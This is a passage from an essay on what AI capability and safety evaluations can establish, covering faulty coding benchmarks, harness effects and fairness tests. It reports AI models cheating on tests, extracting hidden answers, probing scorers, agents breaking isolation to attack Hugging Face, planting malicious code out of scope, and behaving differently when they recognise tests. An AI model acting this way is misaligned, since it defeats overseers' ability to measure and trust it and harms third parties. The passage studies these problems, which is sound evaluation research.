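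Some of these failures have causes other than shortcuts. A solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong on average will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. Three examples may also be too few for some learners to work out the rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on the puzzles from scratch. It fully solved 2 percent of them after seeing three examples of each, and 58 percent after seeing 24. The extra examples presumably ruled out many of the wrong rules that fit the first three.

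If two rules give the same answer in every case that anyone cares about, there seems to be no good reason to call one of them a shortcut. Which cases matter depends on the job. Beger and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein shapes may do better by using patterns no human would think of. But they want models to use human concepts where people have to work with them and understand their explanations, and where the models will face situations that their examples didn't cover.

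### The exchange in *Nature*

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes their definition of general intelligence as "having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them rather than "superficial engagement". Chen and colleagues use clear cases to judge how much is sufficient. They don't require perfection, since no person is perfect, and they think we should judge machines by the evidence we accept for one another. We can't observe another person's inner experience either, so we credit people with intelligence because of what they say and do.

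Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in Marcus's newsletter. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that its users have since weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but few would say the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

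Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. They also mention medical tests on which models still answered accurately when important information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. If a model can answer correctly without the information a question requires, it must be getting the answer some other way, as Hans did with sums he couldn't add.

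Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether a system can judge, correct its errors or generalise reliably. Their own examples count against this conclusion. Overconfidence and failing when a question changes slightly are both behaviours, and researchers discovered them by observing models in a wider range of conditions, without looking inside them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the older and more demanding idea of intelligence, although that definition is entirely about behaviour. Their actual objection is to the narrow range of behaviour that benchmarks cover.

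Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 as showing that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies predate every model discussed in this section except ELIZA. They add that few companies report meaningful returns from AI. That may be due as much to the companies as to AI, since a firm can also fail to profit from an intelligent employee.

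Salvaggio instead objects that engineers built language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so using those signs as a test is circular. This seems right about ordinary conversation. A system trained on a great deal of human writing will tend to sound like a person whether or not it thinks, which is one reason open-ended conversation no longer persuades Deutsch. The objection is weaker against the proof of Erdős Problem 1196, because people had not written that proof down for the model to imitate, and mathematicians could check it regardless of how human it sounded.

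Chen and colleagues are right that we judge other people by their behaviour, but we also know a good deal about how people work. When a colleague explains a legal case well, we can assume that she will remember the conversation tomorrow and notice if a page is missing from the file, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the other two. We don't yet have the same grounds for assuming this about a language model, given GPT-5's uneven scores. A tester has to check each ability separately in a machine, and needs to see more behaviour, of more kinds, to justify the conclusion we would draw about a person after a short talk.

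## What capability evaluations of AI systems can establish

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair a program or break into a computer. A pass is more informative than a failure. Solving a new problem within the rules shows that the system can solve it, at least with the software, budget and instructions it had. A system that fails might still succeed with more time, better tools or a differently worded request. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős Problem 1, for example, was correct and earned no credit only because it went over budget.

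Even many failures in a row can't rule out a low success rate. A system that succeeds at a task 3 percent of the time would fail every attempt in about one of every twenty sets of 100 attempts, so a tester who sees 100 straight failures can't confidently exclude that rate. At that rate, another hundred attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that the later user works under the tester's conditions, but a determined user will look for conditions in which the system succeeds more often.

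Claims that a method can't do something have a poor record in machine learning. In argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, the researcher Ben Recht says that papers making such claims are invalid, because somebody soon changes the rules slightly and gets the method to work.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

For many purposes, it's enough to know what a model does under ordinary conditions. A company choosing a model to answer its customers' emails, for example, can ignore what the model might do under other conditions. But a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know that it can't do something, and tests support that kind of conclusion least well.

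OpenAI faced this problem before releasing Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions for each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical.

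That is a weaker claim than that Astra had the ability, but OpenAI considered it enough reason to act. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring what the model did during training and testing. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold, given "the right tools and access".

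Failure at a task never proves that a model lacks an ability, but it can be strong evidence when the task is easy and the conditions are generous. A model that can't exploit a simple flaw in an unprotected program, even after someone has pointed out the flaw and given it every useful tool, is very unlikely to find unknown flaws in a bank's systems. Failure at a hard task with few tools is much weaker evidence. As models begin to pass the easy tasks, developers lose their best evidence that a model is safe because it is incapable.

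All this assumes that the scores are accurate, and in 2026 several organisations that rely on AI benchmarks found that theirs weren't.

### Tests that reject working repairs

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of whether a model could repair software. Each of its 500 problems starts with a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

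OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair problems. It had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review. At least six engineers looked at each of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

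Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details missing from the bug report. One report was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The programmer who made the original change wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests look for that name. A model that fixed the tool correctly but called its function something else would fail. Other tests covered more than the task described. One came from a change that fixed three bugs, although the model was told about only one.

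The 59.4 percent comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A system that solved all the problems except these would score about 84 percent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, perhaps partly because systems that solved problems honestly had few left that they could pass. The small gain could have been mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

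### Answers the models had already seen

Some models passed some of the nearly impossible problems, and GPT-5.2 passed 31. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description never clearly specified. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so the solution apparently relied on memory of the real change.

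Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them while asking, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score.

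OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the newer test's public set as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those tasks to be broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken overall.

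The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, since some of the faulty tests accept an incomplete repair. Others probably required the model to guess or remember what the original programmer had done. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable as written and describes the benchmark as testing a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds".

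The two audits probably overstate the share of errors that lower scores. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find correct repairs that the tests rejected and unlikely to find incorrect ones that they accepted. A company that sells models also has more reason to look for errors that lower their scores. But the second audit did report faults that had inflated scores, and the human engineers found more of these than the AI agents did.

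### Three scores for one model

A system can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring process. A clear example comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models and is best known for a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time.

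When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts.

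| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This sensibly prevents a model from benefiting by cheating, but the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with an ability it may not have. Excluding them avoids both problems, but it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model. The resulting interval had an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider the figure from any of the three methods a robust measurement.

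It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The grounds were other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in what models can do. These are reasonable grounds, but they mean that an independent test contributed little to an important conclusion about the model's limits. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

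Capability estimates can be uncertain even when a model doesn't cheat. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little left with which to find the limit of its ability. Lee also notes that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while in most jobs people have to deal with one another and their goals can change as they work. Even a 12-hour result achieved without cheating is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do in 12 hours at an ordinary office.

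### How common cheating is

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at how often models cheat in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, while staying within the part of the system that the rules allow it to attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models it checked tried to cheat some of the time. For instance, models searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal the flag. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

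AISI used another language model to find the cheating, and regards its figures as lower bounds because that monitor misses some cases. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff also read the records of its published tests, and believe that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. This is reassuring, but any cheating the staff failed to notice would still be counted as an honest pass.

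*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight benchmarks by building a program to attack their scoring software. The program solved none of the tasks, but it scored 100 percent on six of the benchmarks, about 98 percent on the seventh and 73 percent on the eighth. A high score on these benchmarks therefore can't show ability until someone has checked how the system got it, although this doesn't mean that the models on their leaderboards cheated.

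### The agents that wanted to know how they would be scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, reports their findings.

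Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and within hours they had a way to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But their messages and written reasoning showed that they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had got the flag improperly. They therefore spent days looking for a way to make an illegitimate success look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning more about the scorer.

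The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives depends on what the agents wrote, but AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Still, the agents had no further use for the flags they stole, so an interest in the scorer explains their behaviour better.

This may be the purest example of conformity in the dispute. The agents already had the accepted answer and tried to meet what they took to be the tester's expectations about how to reach it. A score from such a run would be no evidence of whether they could do the assigned task. But as with Clever Hans, a real ability produced the misleading score. Breaking into a working company's systems is better evidence of hacking skill than most benchmark results, even though nobody had set it as a test. It is weaker evidence about any single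 agent, because hundreds of them shared what they learned, and Wijk and colleagues doubt that one working alone could have achieved as much.

### The software around the model

A score can also change while the model and the tasks stay the same, because it can depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test that grew out of Chollet's coloured grids, shows how much the harness can matter. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

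*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. Each row below gives the results for one setting of how much Astra reasons before it acts.

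| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. Oddly, in the left-hand column, it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. Whatever the reason, a tester who had only that column would have badly misjudged how well Astra could play these games.

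OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. As a result, the model had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

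ARC Prize replies that the standard harness provides all the information a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. It also wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions. But identical conditions can favour some models. When the harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, performance will drop more for a model trained to rely on that reasoning.

Which result is more useful depends on the question. Someone comparing how well two models keep their own notes should use the standard harness. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should use the best harness anyone can build, because an attacker will. Models should not be compared using scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the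 standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7 percent, about eight times Sol's.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and goals and aren't as open-ended as the real world.

### Which of these cases support the conformity objection

Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reviews several of these episodes and argues that an unbroken benchmark would measure agreement with a fixed record of human judgements. It traces modern benchmarks back to BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 to score a machine's translation by how many word sequences it shares with human translations. BLEU's inventors called it an understudy for human judges. On this account, later researchers forgot that it was only a stand-in and built modern benchmarks the same way.

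BLEU and the test that looks for `get_annotation` can fairly be said to measure only conformity to the tester's expectations, but SWE-bench measures more than that when it works properly. A sound hidden test runs the repaired program and checks whether the bug is gone, so it will accept a working repair that no person has written. OpenAI's engineers could call the other tests faulty because they had this standard to compare them with. Astra also finished the ARC-AGI-3 games without reproducing anyone's moves. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels.

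The audits support the evidential reading, that a score is weak evidence of ability, but they also strengthen the critics' case. In 2024 OpenAI had paid experts to remove exactly this kind of unfair problem, yet many remained, and the replacement it recommended turned out to have the same faults. Apparently even people trying hard to accept every correct answer can't foresee all the forms a correct answer might take. This is a practical version of the premise that testers can draw only on what they already know or expect. Testers can correct the key once someone produces a good answer that it rejects, but until then they may not know that anything is wrong.

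The harness results don't support the objection. They show that a score depends on both the model and its software, just as an astronomer's observations depend on both her and her telescope. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. The scoring rule was partly insecure, which better engineering could fix. But METR could call the behaviour cheating only because it knew what the task was, independently of what the scorer would accept. If a score were nothing but agreement with the scoring rule, as the definitional reading holds, the 270-hour figure would have to be correct.

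Recht defines evaluation as measuring "the difference between articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance". By this definition, evaluation always begins with what people expect. But their expectations alone don't determine the result, which can surprise them. For example, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when the systems solved a game, but learned from its own test that this was wrong.

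The best recent argument for the causal reading, that testing and training to the test suppress intelligence, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he blames the year's security incidents on companies that train models to maximise crude measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He thinks this produces cheating, flattery and confident wrong answers, and calls the result "distorted intelligence". AISI's findings partly fit this view, since more capable models didn't generally cheat more, which suggests that the details of training matter. But Acemoglu cites no experiment that compares models trained with and without such measures. "Distorted" is also a better word than "suppressed", because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a great deal of ingenuity, nearly all of it aimed at the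 scorer.

### What rankings can still tell us

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with him, reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the usual complaints that fixed tests narrow what researchers work on, that competition encourages gaming, and that results often don't carry over to the real world. Hardt also thinks scores are especially deceptive when people use them to compare humans with machines.

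*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends benchmarks by arguing that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, and that people have wrongly focused on the scores. Its main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals at classifying them and set off the present boom in AI. Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection of messy material from the web, and made it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the best-known network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as before. The scores themselves don't carry over even between similar collections.

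This is good evidence that a ranking doesn't merely reflect the quirks of whoever made the test. If it did, two such different collections should have ranked the networks differently. But every network in that experiment learned from the same pictures before its test. Language models learn from different data, most of it secret, and some have had far more practice than others at a given kind of question. Their rankings often change from one benchmark to another, even when the benchmarks are closely related.

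Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same practice before the test, much as a teacher who can't stop some pupils from seeing past papers can hand them out to everybody. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested a version that needs no separate set of practice questions with answers. The models' rankings on two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, differed noticeably before the practice and were much more similar after it. The procedure makes the comparison fairer, but it shows which model does best after some preparation, and a user who takes a model as it comes may care more about how it does without any.

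Other recent studies have compared rankings on a benchmark with rankings on more realistic material. *SHELF* (2026) used artificial library records to rank 24 models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. The ranking was similar to those from two collections of real records, although the two real rankings were closer to each other. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranked 12 models by how well they predict what happens when a company changes something, then compared this ranking with one based on changes that real companies had made. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and in 89 percent of pairs, the model that did better on the benchmark also predicted the real changes better.

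That result is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the correlation ran from 0.50 to 0.92, and a separate test gave only modest evidence that the models differed in real forecasting ability. Several models in the middle had almost identical scores on the real changes, so their order could easily have been different. Still, the same five models ranked highest on both lists and the same three ranked lowest, so a buyer could reasonably use the benchmark to avoid those three.

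Rankings also depend on consistent conditions. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an established collection of test results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four they dropped because of answer format. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question and Desai and colleagues had not, so some models presumably gave answers in a form the key didn't accept.

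A ranking of models doesn't establish whether the best one is dangerous. OpenAI needed to know whether Astra could break into well-defended systems, and learning that it was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol would not have settled that. Rankings can help indirectly, through the kind of reasoning METR used in June. If existing models fall short of a threshold and a new one is only slightly better, the new one probably falls short too. But a new model may be much better, as on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, where Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had about two months earlier.

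## What behavioural safety tests of AI systems can establish

BBQ, the bias test with the question about Maria and John at the gym, covers nine kinds of prejudice found in the English-speaking United States. Parrish, Chen and colleagues wrote its questions by hand. Some, like the gym question, leave out the information needed to answer them. Others include it, and the model should then use that information even when it contradicts a stereotype.

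Sanmi Koyejo argues that a biased but alert model can pass the questions with missing information. According to TecnoAndroid, he also thinks the test will count an unbiased model as prejudiced if the model reads carelessly and doesn't notice that information is missing.

BBQ is a behavioural safety test, meaning that it tests what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. Such tests are designed to measure conformity. A developer who checks whether a model refuses to help a poisoner, or uses only the computers it has permission to use, wants the expected response, not an original one. A high score shows agreement with the tester's expectations, which is not a flaw in these tests. The important question is whether the model has a lasting disposition to behave that way or has only recognised what the tester wants. Deutsch's exam in disobedience went wrong because the pupils knew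 how to earn the marks, and safety tests can go wrong for the same reason.

### How little a pass can require

In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on the fairness benchmark BBQ with a single example. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had been trained on a large amount of text but not as an assistant, and it answered 79.9 percent of the questions correctly. With one worked example in its instructions, it scored 99 percent, compared with 96.1 percent for the version its developer had trained at length. Training the model on one example instead raised its score to 92.9 percent. The model's written reasoning suggested that it had learned one rule, which was to answer "not enough information" whenever the text points to nobody in particular.

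The single training example more likely taught the model how BBQ works than removed a prejudice, because one example could remove only a shallow prejudice. What the model learned carried over poorly to StereoSet, another bias benchmark, where its score rose only from 27.6 to 43 percent.

*Bias in Language Models* gives a more direct reason to doubt that short tests predict ordinary use. It compared standard short tests of whether a model links occupations with a gender against longer texts that models wrote, including children's bedtime stories and English exercises. The model that was least biased on the short tests was also the least biased in longer texts no more often than would be expected by chance. The comparison covered only one type of bias and used short tests other than BBQ. Still, Desai and colleagues observe that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report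 for a new model.

Desai and colleagues also found that DecodingTrust-Fair may penalise knowledge. The test gives a model someone's race, gender, age and education, among other details, and has it predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how evenly the predictions fall across groups, so a model that knows more about actual inequality may do worse.

A model can also have a real disposition that holds only in some settings. Nearly all safety tests are in English, and a second Stanford study that TecnoAndroid describes found that some attacks on models' safeguards failed in English but succeeded in other languages. However, translating a test can accidentally make a question vaguer or harder, which may explain some of the safeguard failures.

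### Two explanations of a pass

A model that stays within its limits throughout a test may be well-disposed and likewise stay within them anywhere else, or it may stay within them only when it classifies the situation as a test. To compare these two hypotheses, a tester has to know how likely the result would be under each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be well-disposed or test-recognising before the test. A well-disposed model passes 99 percent of the time and fails only when it misreads an instruction. A test-recognising model always behaves when it recognises the test and oversteps half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises the test 90 percent of the time, it passes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is well-disposed is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or 51 percent, so the tester has learned almost nothing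 from the pass. A failure is five times as likely from a test-recognising model, so it lowers that chance from 50 to 17 percent.

| How often a test-recognising model notices the test | How often it passes | Chance that the model is well-disposed, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| 20% | 60% | 62% | 2% |

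A pass is usually the more informative result in a capability evaluation, but in a behavioural safety test a failure usually tells us more. The top row is the exception. If a model that recognises tests never misses the signs of one, the only model that can fail is a well-disposed one that makes a mistake. Koyejo's complaint about BBQ is similar.

More tests can make up for weak evidence if each one gives a test-recognising model a fresh chance to miss the signs. In the 90 percent case, a hundred passes in a row would then raise the chance that the model is well-disposed to about 98 percent. But tests written by the same people tend to look alike. If the model detects a feature they all share, it will detect it every time, and the extra passes will add very little evidence.

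The calculation leaves out a model that oversteps half the time, whether or not anyone is testing it. Such a model would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests in a row, so passes are good evidence against open misbehaviour. A developer has to rule out open misbehaviour before worrying about anything subtler.

If a model detects that it is being tested, that doesn't by itself count against it, because it might have behaved the same way anyway, like a careful driver who sees a speed camera but would have kept to the limit without it.

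### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that nobody intended. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, special training reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models frequently recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models knew they were being tested. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training, and in one experimental run it rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

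Developers now discuss whether models recognise that they are being tested in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it privately considered whether it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model also commented on testing about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to Forkast, Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

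These percentages come from different tests and different ways of detecting awareness, so they can't show a trend. If the 29 and 41 percent figures are accurate, they fall between the bottom two rows of the table, where a pass provides some evidence of safety. But they may well be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what happens inside a model with what it writes. They gave six openly available models 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two as a signal for "this is a test". They then checked whether the signal could distinguish new material, namely questions from an honesty benchmark, from real people's conversations.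 In the best layer of each model, the signal was stronger for a random benchmark question than for a random conversation more than 70 percent of the time.

Very little of this internal signal appeared in the models' writing. Another language model read their responses to 1,000 of the honesty questions and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. Questions with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than the others to produce a comment about testing. Heidari and colleagues had told the judging model to choose the lower category when in doubt, which accounts for some of the gap between the signal and the written responses. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversation in many ways, so the signal may partly reflect exam-like wording rather than anything like a belief about being in a test.

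Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model had remarked on being in a test so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable. That decision was reasonable, but a model that doesn't mention being tested shouldn't seem more trustworthy for that reason, because the six models wrote little about what their internal activity seemed to register.

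### What happens when researchers weaken the awareness

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse, much as Pfungst put blinders on Clever Hans. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while the effects on other tests were limited (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

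If the model had been behaving well mainly to impress testers, we would expect a bigger change. The result therefore favours the well-disposed hypothesis on most of what Anthropic tested, but leaves the question open for misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations for the misuse result. The model may be more willing to help with harmful projects in real use than its test results suggest. Or it may recognise harmful requests partly by wondering whether they are tests, and would do the same with a real criminal. The second explanation is plausible, since a contrived story is suspicious whoever tells it. As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

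But the suppression mostly reduced what the model wrote about testing and had much less effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. A small change in behaviour might only mean that the suppression was too weak, just as Pfungst's blinders were too small at first.

Heidari and colleagues instead strengthened the internal signal in four models. Comments about testing increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers measured only the comments, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have behaved any better. Some of the stronger interventions made one model return empty responses. Interfering with a model's internal activity can evidently disturb more than its awareness of testing, so a tester who sees it behave differently afterwards can't assume that awareness was the reason.

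### Two tests of staying within scope

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

Britain's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install, in 29.2 percent of its runs in the institute's simulated cybersecurity tests. Sol did so in 6.3 percent of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning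 that it was harmless or that no rule expressly forbade it.

Two tests that seem to measure the same disposition ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues found similar disagreement among bias benchmarks. As with bias, one explanation is that "staying within scope" covers several different things. A model might leave a forbidden shortcut alone and still attack an outsider when that seems to help with the task.

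Another explanation is that Astra recognised OpenAI's test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, describes what appears to be the same test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym and hid a second flag in the surrounding software as a temptation. The post calls the situation contrived and easy to recognise, and reports that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. If so, either hypothesis would predict the 0 percent. In a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

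A failure can also be less informative if the model knows it is being tested. The Institute warned that Astra may have attacked partly because it knew the targets were simulated. Shooting people in a video game doesn't show a willingness to shoot them in the street. The Institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow its instructions. That seems right, because in some tests it had explicitly told the model that anything not listed was out of bounds, and the model could have obeyed just as easily in a simulation. OpenAI's agents also attacked a real company in July, which makes the simulation a weaker excuse. But the Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the 29.2 percent reflects the model's tendencies, not what a customer would see.

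### The model that OpenAI didn't release

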